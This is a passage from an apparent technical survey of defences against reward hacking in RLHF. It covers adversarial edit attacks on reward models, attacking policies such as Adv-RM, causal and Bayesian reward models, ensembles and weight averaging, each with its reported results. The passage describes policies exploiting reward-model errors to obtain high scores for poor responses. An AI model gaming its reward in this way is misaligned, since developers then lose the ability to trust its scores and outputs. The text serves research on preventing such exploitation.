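| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% | 0.173 | 63.4% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% | 0.171 | 62.7% |
| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% | 0.177 | 62.9% |

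Combined training cut the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, while average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. It barely reduced the success rate of masked-model swaps, although these attacks needed an average of 83 edits instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues note that such swaps tend to leave the text more readable than the other word and character edits. A policy in training also writes mostly readable text, so this weakness may matter more in practice than a weakness to scrambled letters.

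The success rates are high partly because the researchers searched extensively, using up to 512 rounds of edits per response. In a separate test, they show that a smaller search makes a model look much safer than it is. They also tested only prompts that every model had ranked correctly before the attack, so the table doesn't show how the models behave on pairs that were already difficult.

Paraphrase training, which worked well in *reWordBench*, did little here. The two results are compatible because *reWordBench* tests every model on the same changes, whereas this search keeps whichever edits raise the score of the model under attack. Larger models aren't reliably more robust either. Among three related reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs, the one with 3 billion parameters was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

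Every kind of adversarial training lowered the clean loss, but some of the improvement comes from selection, because the researchers aimed to choose the penalty strengths in this table for the lowest loss on the same development data. Lower loss also didn't always mean higher accuracy, since paraphrase training produced both the lowest loss and the lowest accuracy. The differences in accuracy are small, so they are better evidence that adversarial training did little or no harm to accuracy than they are for any ranking of the methods.

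Tamber and colleagues then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the standard reward model and on combined models of medium and high strength. The high-strength reward model had a worse clean loss than the standard one, but a language-model judge preferred policies trained on it in 46.5% of comparisons and those trained on the standard model in 42.5%, with the rest ties. With double the KL penalty, the figures were 45.8% and 38.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences between medium and high strength were not.

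The policies trained on the more robust reward models also stayed closer to the starting model, but that alone probably doesn't explain why they did better. With the standard reward model, doubling the KL penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model, lowered the policy's win rate against the untrained model from 55.5% to 52.5%. More likely, the robust models scored the unusual responses that arise during training more accurately, which the clean loss doesn't measure.

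### Using models to find the failures

Edits to existing responses cover only some of the ways a policy might exploit a reward model. Adv-RM, which Bukharin and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a separate policy to search for others. According to Tamber and colleagues, this policy learns to write poor responses that the reward model scores highly and that are unlike those in the training data. The developers then train the reward model on these responses as examples of bad answers. This search resembles over-optimisation in RLHF, but it happens before the real policy is trained, and developers use the results to correct the reward model. Tamber and colleagues point out that the work on Adv-RM did not test the corrected models against standard attacks.

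REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, also generates new responses, but it uses the reward model's own scores to choose each token. To find good responses that the reward model underrates, it starts with a policy trained on the preferences and selects the likely next tokens that lower the score. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, it starts with a policy trained on reversed labels and selects tokens that raise the score.

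REFORM does this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence the model most. It keeps only the new responses that reverse the ranking, adds them to the data with the intended labels, and retrains the model. On one dataset, this raised the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790. REFORM can search with existing policies that already reflect the preferences or their reverse, whereas Adv-RM has to train an attacking policy.

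The retrained models were more robust on average to added length, repetition and misspellings, but slightly less robust to changes in capitalization. According to the paper's summary, this robustness did not sacrifice quality, but accuracy on unaltered pairs fell slightly, from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test had only 512 pairs, so the drops amount to 3 and about 9 pairs, and the tests are too small to distinguish no loss in accuracy from a loss of a few percentage points. Policies trained with the new reward models were about as fluent as before and slightly less harmful, according to a language-model judge.

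REFORM relies on the new responses being as good or as bad as intended. If the policy trained on the preferences writes a bad answer, REFORM may add it to the data as a good one. The reward model scored that answer low, so the Bradley–Terry gradient on the false label would be large. The researchers used two language models to check how often the responses were as intended, and suggest human labels as a further safeguard.

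### Removing reliance on length and style

Researchers use causal reward modelling to try to prevent the causal confusion described earlier. They usually treat correctness and relevance as real causes of people's preferences, and length, formatting and flattery as spurious features.

RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025, removes the influence of spurious features by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts. If both responses were written for other prompts, RRM labels the pair a tie, so training penalises a model for favouring the longer one. The method doesn't need a list of spurious features, but it needs a lot of data. In the REFORM comparison, it expanded the training set from 42,537 pairs to 340,296.

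Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, combine such ties with examples of real differences in quality. In their method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question and rewrites an answer to be better or worse in one of them. These pairs carry ordinary preference labels. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties, with the loss

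$$L_{\mathrm{tie}}=-\tfrac12\left[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

This loss is lowest when the reward gap $\Delta$ is zero. A model trained on the ties alone could minimize it by giving every response the same score, but the rewritten answers prevent this.

In one set of experiments with a 9-billion-parameter model, Crome raised accuracy from 80.6% to 85.2% on RewardBench and from 60.0% to 67.9% on a reconstruction of *reWordBench*. RRM reached 82.5% and 64.7%. Unlike the paraphrase penalty, both methods improved accuracy on original and altered pairs.

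Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, use a different signal, namely how well a response reveals the prompt it answers. They trained a small network, called a decoder, to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. For each prompt it saw four responses by different writers, so it could learn what the responses had in common and disregard their varying length and tone. The decoder's prediction error, $e$, is low when a response stays close to the prompt. Their reward model, CARP, adds this error to the Bradley–Terry loss:

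$$L=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta+k(e^+-e^-)\big)$$

Here $e^+$ and $e^-$ are the errors for the better and worse responses, and $k$ sets their weight. If the better response also has the lower error, the added term is negative and the model must widen the reward gap to reach the same loss. With enough data and a flexible network, the trained model gives the ordinary score minus $k$ times $e$, which amounts to a bonus for relevance.

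The decoder gave the original response a lower error than its longer or more flattering rewrite 87.7% of the time. The decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones, so it adds information missing from the preference labels. The table shows the accuracy of 9-billion-parameter models on RewardBench.

| Method | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | All pairs |
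|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.4% | 63.4% | 89.7% | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| RRM | 97.2% | 68.0% | 81.0% | 91.4% | 85.9% |
| CARP | 94.7% | 68.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% |

Both methods improved overall accuracy but lost some accuracy on Safety. For CARP, Lu and colleagues explain that refusing a harmful request can look off-topic because the refusal may say little about what the user asked, whereas a dangerous answer addresses it directly. They switched off the extra term for the most extreme 7% of training pairs, which reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

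RRM's larger loss may not be typical. Lu and colleagues had to adapt the method because it was designed for models that compare two responses directly. RRM raised Safety accuracy in four of six comparisons by Srivastava and colleagues and lowered it by at most 2.8 points in the other two.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to separate the features inside the network. Their method, CausalRM, divides the internal representation of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. A second model learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training alters the representation to make those predictions fail. Another term in the training objective limits how much information the reward part can hold.

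CausalRM raised average accuracy from 70.6% to 72.3% on dialogue data like that used in training, and from 59.7% to 62.3% on other dialogue datasets. Average gains in mathematics were similar, although accuracy on one benchmark fell from 60.2% to 58.4%.

In another test, Yang and colleagues added a stock opening phrase to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. Among pairs where only one response had the phrase, the response with the phrase was preferred 94% of the time. A model that fitted those frequencies would add about 2.8 to a response's score for the phrase alone. In the test data, 30% of both preferred and rejected responses had the phrase, so it no longer predicted which response was preferred. The standard model's average accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than that of a model trained and tested without the phrase, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points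 lower.

It isn't clear why CausalRM resisted the phrase so well. The phrase predicted the training labels, so making the second predictor fail should push information about the phrase into the part that determines the reward. The limit on how much information that part can hold may have kept it out. The method doesn't identify which predictive features are causes, so a different spurious feature might still affect the reward.

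### When length is evidence of quality

Reward models can be biased against long answers, although researchers often assume they favour them. When Lu and colleagues compared longer and shorter versions of the same answers, the standard model ranked the longer version higher only 24.6% of the time. With CARP the figure was 48.0%, which is close to no preference. Yang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer mathematical solutions. A fixed penalty on length would have made both biases worse.

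Length can also be evidence of quality, because quality can affect length. A complete proof is usually longer than an incomplete one, and a clearer explanation may need more words. Srivastava and colleagues similarly note that changing an answer's clarity can change its length.

A small calculation shows what a reward model loses by ignoring it. Suppose true quality $q$ is normally distributed with variance 1, and the model can judge it only roughly, through a signal $m$ equal to $q$ plus independent noise of variance 1. Let length $\ell$, measured in standard deviations from its average, have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. The best estimate of quality from both is

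$$\hat q = 0.43\,m+0.29\,\ell$$

On a fixed set of answers, this estimate ranks 77.3% of pairs correctly, against 75.0% for an estimate that ignores length. But a policy can easily pad its answers, and padding by one standard deviation raises the score by 0.29 without improving quality. Using length therefore helps when the model ranks answers whose writers can't see the score, but becomes a weakness when a policy trains on the score.

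### Whether robust and accurate models must differ

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) gives a simple example of this conflict. A classifier must predict whether a label is +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each only slightly related to the label.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature and 100 independent weak ones. The strong feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature is normally distributed with variance 1 and an average of 0.3 in the direction of the label. The mean of the weak features has the same sign as the label 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that uses this mean is 99.9% accurate. If an adversary can shift every feature by 0.6, the average becomes 0.3 in the wrong direction and the classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. A shift of 0.6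 can't reverse the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. This robust classifier is about 5 points less accurate on clean data, and more training data wouldn't close the gap.

Their general result gives a limit. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's error on clean data is $\delta$, its accuracy under attack is at most

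$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p$ is 0.95, a classifier with 1% error on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The attack makes the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other, so a classifier that uses them correctly on clean data must be misled by them under attack.

The results for the paraphrase penalty partly fit this example. In three of the four categories, accuracy fell on original pairs and rose on altered ones, as it would if the model had stopped using features that were useful but easy to change. One such feature is the box around correct mathematical answers, which is an accident of the test set. A drop in accuracy matters if the model has stopped using informative length, but not if it has only stopped using the box, and we can't tell which happened from held-out accuracy alone. The fourth category, safety, doesn't fit the example because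 accuracy fell on both original and altered pairs.

Adversarial training doesn't show the same conflict. Tamber and colleagues made simple edits much less successful with a drop of only 0.4 points. This is consistent with the limit above. Their standard model's average error was about 37%, and at that level the limit is above 1 whenever $p$ is greater than about 0.73, so it rules nothing out. In the example, only classifiers that are already close to perfect have to choose between accuracy and robustness. A reward model with 63% accuracy could correct many errors without becoming easier to attack.

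Crome improved accuracy on both original and altered pairs, but it also used extra examples generated by a language model, so its gains don't rule out a trade-off when the available information is fixed. Srivastava and colleagues also tried a version of Crome that rewrites the worse answer to match the better one's content and labels the two as a tie. This version did best on altered pairs, while the version with unrelated questions did best on original pairs. Robustness and accuracy on the original pairs may therefore start to conflict once a method has made the improvements that help both.

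## Limiting extreme scores and averaging several reward models

Paraphrases, adversarial edits and rewritten answers change the examples a reward model learns from. Developers can also keep the data the same and change how the model, or a group of models, scores responses. Because a policy in training moves towards overrated responses, the methods below try to prevent extreme scores or reduce their influence.

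### How the Bradley–Terry loss pushes scores apart

The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the reward gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. A gap of 4 means near-certainty, but widening it to 8 still lowers the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces where in the network this growth happens.

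A reward model's last layer multiplies a vector of weights, $W$, by the hidden state $h$, the network's internal representation at the end of the response. The score is therefore

$$r=\|W\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length, or norm, of a vector and $\psi$ is the angle between the two. For a preference pair with hidden states $h^+$ and $h^-$, the gradient on $W$ has size

$$\sigma(-\Delta)\,\|h^+-h^-\|$$

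Early in training the two hidden states are close together, so the second factor is small. Later the gap $\Delta$ is large, so the first factor is small. The last layer therefore changes little, and in the experiments its norm stayed near its starting value of 1. The network has to widen the gap by moving the hidden states apart instead. The distance between them grew throughout training, much more for some pairs than for others.

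Hong and colleagues argue that this uneven growth is the main source of over-optimisation. The network has stretched its hidden states to fit the training responses, and that stretching may not suit other responses. In their standard models, the norms of the hidden states did shift between training data and unseen data.

Two alternative losses give mixed support to this explanation. One widens the gaps further, and it did worse than the standard loss in every test on four models. The other divides out the size of the scores. It did worst of all, though it should have helped if size were only harmful. The size of a score seems to carry useful information even though it also does harm, which is why Hong and colleagues prefer a mild penalty.

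### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

Their penalty, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds the square of the average score in each training batch to the loss:

$$L=L_{\mathrm{BT}}+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i=1}^{|B|}\left(r_i^++r_i^-\right)\right)^2$$

Here $|B|$ is the number of pairs in the batch, $r_i^+$ and $r_i^-$ are the scores of the better and worse responses in pair $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

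As printed, the penalty formula pulls every response in a batch equally, in proportion to the batch's average score. A batch with one score of +10 and one of −10 has an average of zero and incurs no penalty. This doesn't match the paper's explanation that the penalty pulls on each response in proportion to its own score, and so acts most strongly on outliers. A penalty on the average of the squared scores would do that.

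The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the scores for different prompts can drift apart. The printed version of the penalty discourages this drift because it keeps the average score of each batch near zero, and each batch mixes prompts at random. A developer who wants to copy the method would need to check which of the two penalties the researchers' code applies.

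Hong and colleagues tested the method with a published reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human annotators. They trained on 51,200 pairs of answers that 17 language models had written, then ran four tests. The first used the same prompts and other answers by the same 17 models. The second used new prompts, the third used answers by four new language models, and the fourth used both. They measured accuracy in the first test and Kendall's τ in the others, which is the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The table shows results for two reward models with 3 billion parameters.

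| Test | Llama, standard | Llama, with penalty | Qwen, standard | Qwen, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts and writers (accuracy) | 84.8% | 84.9% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New prompts (τ) | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.720 |
| New writers (τ) | 0.620 | 0.640 | 0.592 | 0.599 |
| New prompts and writers (τ) | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.587 | 0.611 |

A τ of 0.705 means that the standard Qwen model ranked about 85% of pairs correctly on new prompts, the same as on familiar ones. When the answers also came from unfamiliar models, it ranked about 79% correctly. Unfamiliar models' answers therefore lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did, as in the translation experiment described earlier, although the pairs in the different tests may not be equally hard.

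The penalty improved every figure in the table, but the largest gain in τ means that only about 1.2 percentage points more pairs were ranked correctly. For two smaller models, the gains on the three harder tests ranged from almost nothing to 0.7 points.

The effect was much larger on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups answer pairs by difficulty. In the hard pairs, the worse answer is longer and better formatted. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model and varied the strength of the penalty.

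| Strength $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The paper's main reported gain, of more than 5%, is on the hard pairs. Accuracy on easy pairs fell by almost as much, and overall accuracy didn't change. This would be expected if the penalty made the model rely less on length and formatting, which are misleading cues in hard pairs but may often be correct ones in easy pairs. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how it affects the policy's performance. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier finding that accuracy on hard pairs is most closely related to a policy's later performance, while accuracy on easy pairs has almost no relation to it.

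They then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on each reward model, using a $\lambda$ of 0.001 for the penalised one. They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge answers and corrects the win rate for length.

| Policy | Average response length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained on the standard reward model | 2,180 | 8.41% |
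| Trained on the penalised reward model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The paper reports responses 40% shorter than those of the policy before reinforcement learning. It also reports a 7% higher win rate than the policy trained on the standard reward model, but this is a relative gain, equal to 0.61 percentage points. The shorter responses are the clearer result. In a separate run with ArmoRM as the judge of true quality, the policy trained on the standard reward model stopped improving in the second half of training, while the other policy kept improving.

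### Combining the scores of several models

Sum-to-zero regularisation changes a single reward model. An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same response, and it can expose an error on which its members disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ scores:

$$R_{\mathrm{mean}}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad R_{\mathrm{min}}=\min_i r_i,\qquad R_{\mathrm{var}}=R_{\mathrm{mean}}-\frac{c}{k}\sum_i\left(r_i-R_{\mathrm{mean}}\right)^2$$

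The mean weights all the models equally, and the minimum uses only the lowest score. The third rule starts from the mean and subtracts $c$ times the variance, so a response is penalized more when its scores vary more across the models. Coste and colleagues found that a $c$ of 0.5 worked best, though many other values worked well.

The invented example below has three reward models and four responses to one prompt.

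| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good answer | 1.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.50 |
| Better answer in an unfamiliar style | 2.5 | 3.2, 2.4, 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.31 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 0 | 4.6, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | −0.65 |
| Bad answer that all models overrate | 0 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

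The mean ranks the bad answer that one model overrates above the ordinary good one. Both cautious rules rank that bad answer last, but they also rank the unfamiliar answer, the best of the four, below the ordinary good one. A policy trained on either rule would learn to avoid the unfamiliar style. The scores alone can't show whether the models disagree because a response is bad or because it is new.

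Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance also requires the models to share a scale. After ordinary training, one model could score every response to a prompt 3 points lower than the other models do. The minimum would then come from that model alone, and the variance penalty would count a harmless offset as disagreement.

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in the same kind of experiment that Gao and colleagues used, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They trained ensembles of five reward models, most of them with only 44 million parameters, on 46,000 prompts. They ran their main comparisons with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped, to approximate the rate at which annotators disagree.

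Best-of-$n$ sampling used up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With clean labels, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models. With flipped labels, the advantage rose to about 75%. Ensembles that used the minimum score or a variance penalty showed no over-optimisation in either case, but those that used the mean score over-optimised with flipped labels.

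Over-optimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning, where the cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality. In this experiment, a cautious ensemble therefore reduced quality less than a strong KL penalty did.

### Why shared errors survive

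All three rules fail in the last row of the example. As Coste and colleagues point out, taking the minimum prevents over-optimisation only if at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The variance is close to zero when all the models make similar errors.

Averaging has a similar limit. Suppose each model's errors have variance 1, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$. The error of the mean then has variance

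$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In the earlier example of 100 equally good responses, a single model overrated its top-scoring response by about 2.5. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces this error to about 1.9, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 1.8.

The members of an ensemble usually have a lot in common. Coste and colleagues trained all of theirs from the same pretrained language model and on the same pairs, including the same wrong labels. The members differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and in the order of the data. Such an ensemble can reveal errors that depend on these random differences, which often occur where the data is sparse. But if the annotators favoured long answers, every member will learn to favour them too.

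Later in 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues studied the question in *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*. "Reward hacking" is another name for a policy exploiting errors in its reward.

Giving the ensemble members different training data or different pretrained models would make their errors less alike. But Coste and colleagues gave every member the full dataset rather than splitting it among them, because models trained on less of it were less accurate.

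Attempts to reduce the compute that ensembles need tend to give their members more in common. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three last layers, each producing its own score. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, it reached about the same gold score as three separate models and needed one pass over the data instead of three. But the three scores come from the same hidden state, so if the network fails to represent an important quality of a response, none of the scores can reflect it.

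A more recent test found only small gains in accuracy from an ensemble. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) included an ensemble among their baselines in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, and tested it with two language models, two sizes of training set and four benchmarks. The ensemble was more accurate than a single standard model in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points, and less accurate in the other two, by 1.2 and 2.5 points. These figures are weak evidence about over-optimisation, because an ensemble should help most on the unusual responses that a policy finds during training.

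### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, propose a different kind of average as a remedy for both distribution shift and inconsistent preference labels. Developers fine-tune several reward models as they would for an ensemble. They then average the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to make one new model:

$$\bar\theta=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

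Here $\theta_i$ contains all the weights of model $i$. Training takes as much compute as it does for an ensemble, but scoring a response requires running only one network. At two bytes per parameter, five reward models with 8 billion parameters each occupy about 80 gigabytes, while their average occupies about 16.

Averaging the weights of several models gives nearly the same result as averaging their scores when the weights are close together. Each model's score equals the averaged model's score, plus a term proportional to the difference in weights, plus terms that depend on the curvature of the score. The differences from the average sum to zero, so averaging the scores cancels the proportional terms and leaves only the curvature terms. These are small when the weights are close together, but they can be large when the weights are far apart, and the averaged model may then behave unlike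 any of its members.

Averaging the weights of two reward models can change the scores even when the models agree. Suppose one model has two internal units that measure correctness, $c$, and relevance, $v$, and its last layer computes the score $3c+v$. A second model has the same units in the opposite order, with its last layer reversed to match, so it gives identical scores. If a developer averages the two models' weights, both units become $(c+v)/2$ and both weights in the last layer become 2. The new score is $2c+2v$, which counts correctness and relevance equally instead of counting correctness three times as much.

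*WARM* relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights remain "linearly mode connected", meaning that performance doesn't collapse along the straight line between one model's weights and another's. The shared starting point helps because units that already have a role in the pretrained network tend to keep it during a short fine-tuning. But it also limits how different the reward models can be, and developers can't use the method to combine reward models built on unrelated language models.

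The curvature terms also make the two averages respond differently to wrong labels. Suppose one of five reward models has memorised a mislabelled answer. A unit in this model detects a phrase from the answer with strength 1, and the last layer gives the unit a weight of 2, so the phrase adds 2 points to a score. In the other four models, both the strength and the weight are zero. Averaging the five scores leaves a bonus of $2/5=0.4$. Averaging the models' weights gives the detector a strength of 0.2 and the last layer a weight of 0.4, so the bonus is $0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$.

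More generally, if a share $p$ of the models has learned such a feature, averaging scores keeps a fraction $p$ of its effect, and averaging weights keeps $p^2$. A feature that all the models have learned keeps its full effect either way. Weight averaging therefore favours features that the training runs share. This should help with random labelling errors if each run memorises different errors. It should also help under distribution shift, to the extent that features found by every run are more likely to hold for new prompts and responses.

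By the same arithmetic, weight averaging could reduce accuracy. If only one model in five has learned to recognise a rare kind of mistake in code, averaging the weights keeps 4% of that skill, while averaging the scores keeps 20%. Weight averaging also keeps errors that all the runs share, such as a preference for length learned from the annotators, or reward gaps that are too small because of frequent labelling errors.

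An averaged model also returns a single score, so developers can't take the lowest of several scores or penalize the variance among them. They could keep the separate models to do this, but would then lose the saving in computation.

### Bayesian reward models

A Bayesian reward model represents its uncertainty by giving each response a probability distribution over possible scores rather than a single score. A wider distribution means greater uncertainty.

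Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, built a network with five final layers, called heads, that each give a mean and a standard deviation for the score. Each training example goes to one randomly chosen head, and the heads learn with a squared error that keeps their scores on a common scale. For a new response, the method's best estimate of the score, called the nominal reward, is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

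The policy then trains on a mixture of two objectives:

$$J=a\,J_{\mathrm{nominal}}+(1-a)\,J_{\mathrm{worst}}$$

$J_{\mathrm{nominal}}$ is the usual RLHF objective with the nominal reward, and $J_{\mathrm{worst}}$ is the same objective with the least favourable head. The mixing weight $a$ sets the trade-off between nominal performance and caution. The method is ordinary RLHF at $a = 1$ and purely pessimistic at $a = 0$, which Yan and colleagues expect to give mediocre results everywhere.

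The trained policies had 8 billion parameters and were tested for accuracy on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. After 200 training steps, policies trained with $a$ set to 0.4 and 0.6 were on average 0.99 and 1.40 points more accurate than those trained with ordinary RLHF. After 800 steps the gains were 2.42 and 2.03 points, partly because ordinary RLHF had begun to make the policy worse on some benchmarks. Like the cautious ensembles, the method helped more when training ran longer.

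In another test, they trained one policy on the lowest of the five scores and another on the highest. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, although it was slower at first on some. They suggest this is because most prompts have several good answers. If the reward model underrates one, the policy can still find another, but pursuing an overrated answer makes the policy steadily worse.

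They also argue that the minimum is safer because it narrows the range of scores, so the policy has less to gain from pursuing meaningless ones. To test this, they replaced the heads' scores with random numbers. Policies trained on the minimum declined less than those trained on a single random score, and policies given a constant reward declined least. But this argument would favour the mean even more, because averaging narrows the range further. For five independent random scores with a standard deviation of 1, the minimum has a standard deviation of about 0.67 and the mean about 0.45. Yet with real reward models the mean did worse than the minimum, and it too led to a decline late in training. Avoiding overrated responses therefore explains the minimum's advantage better than a narrower range does.

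Duan and colleagues build uncertainty into the reward in another way. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model, BNRM, describes each response by a list of factors, $\theta$, and gives each factor a weight in a second list, $\Phi$, which is the same for all responses. The score is

$$r(x,y)=\theta^\top\Phi$$

which means multiplying each factor by its weight and adding up the results. No entry in either list can be negative, and training pushes many of them towards zero. If a response has factors (2, 0, 1) and the weights are (1.5, 0.8, 0), its score is 3. The third factor might be the use of bullet points, which the model detects but has learned not to reward.

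Both lists are probability distributions during training. The distribution over $\theta$ represents ambiguity in a particular judgement, and the distribution over $\Phi$ represents uncertainty about which factors matter at all. The added components lengthened the training of an 8-billion-parameter reward model only from 11.70 to 11.86 hours, whereas an ensemble multiplies the compute by the number of its members.

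BNRM also relied less on length, although it wasn't explicitly trained to. On the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the correlation between a response's length and its score fell from 0.488 with a standard model to 0.123. Accuracy on the easy pairs rose from 76.4% to 82.9%, so BNRM didn't show the trade-off between hard and easy pairs that came with sum-to-zero regularisation. However, it started from a much weaker baseline, which left more room to improve on both.

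The evidence on trained policies is less consistent. Duan and colleagues trained two policies on BNRM's scores and tested them on eight benchmarks. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the policies' starting models, but the individual scores they list give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the first policy's gain comes from two question-answering benchmarks. For the second policy, four of the five rival methods had a higher average than BNRM. In a small blind comparison, two human experts preferred the first policy's answers in 51% of cases and its starting model's in 31%.

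To test noise tolerance, Duan and colleagues trained reward models on 40,000 pairs with 10% to 40% of the labels corrupted. At 40% corruption, BNRM was up to 16.7% more accurate than a standard model, and about as accurate as a standard model trained with 10% to 20% of its labels corrupted. They give full results for 25% corruption, and the table compares these with their clean-label results for a reward model with 2 billion parameters.

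| Benchmark | Standard, clean labels | Standard, 25% corrupted | BNRM, clean labels | BNRM, 25% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source as the training data) | 68.8% | 66.0% | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 61.5% | 83.6% | 78.3% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 65.8% | 75.2% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 61.1% | 72.5% | 67.6% |

BNRM was more accurate than the standard model on every benchmark with corrupted labels, but most of this advantage was also present with clean labels. On Unified-Feedback, its lead grew only from 5.4 to 5.8 points. Corrupting the labels reduced BNRM's accuracy less than the standard model's on three of the four benchmarks and more on RewardBench, where its accuracy on reasoning fell 5.1 points below the standard model's. With a second language model, BNRM lost less accuracy than the standard model on three benchmarks and more on MT-Bench.

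BNRM therefore appears to be more accurate in general and modestly more tolerant of wrong labels. Differences of a point or two are weak evidence either way. For example, with 400,000 training pairs, another baseline in the paper, which continues to learn text generation alongside the preferences, scored 75.3% on Unified-Feedback with corrupted labels and 73.2% with clean ones.

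## What wrong labels do to a reward model

In the last test above, corrupting a quarter of the training labels lowered a standard reward model's accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points on data like its training set. Other experiments have found similarly small losses. But accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so it doesn't capture the main effect of random labelling errors, which is to change how far apart the scores are.

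### What annotator agreement measures

Two people who label the same pair often disagree. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labelled HH-RLHF, the company's public dialogue dataset, and of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites 76% for summaries, and *TaP* (2025) found close to 80% on 300 pairs of language model answers.

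An agreement rate of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of labels are wrong. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently misses it with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability

$$(1-e)^2+e^2$$

Agreement of 63% then implies an error rate of about 25%, and agreement of 80% implies about 11%. Under other assumptions, the same agreement rates imply different error rates. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% the other, two people agree only 58% of the time even if neither makes a mistake. Annotators who share a bias can also agree perfectly and be wrong. *TaP* found that language models used as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, which could reflect either better judgement or shared biases.

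Asking the same person twice rules out differences between people as a cause of inconsistent labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. If we ignore ties, the formula above gives an error rate of 20%. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of those they had rated "slightly better", but the samples are too small to establish the difference. An annotator may also have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of routine greetings, which people must rate even if they don't care about them.

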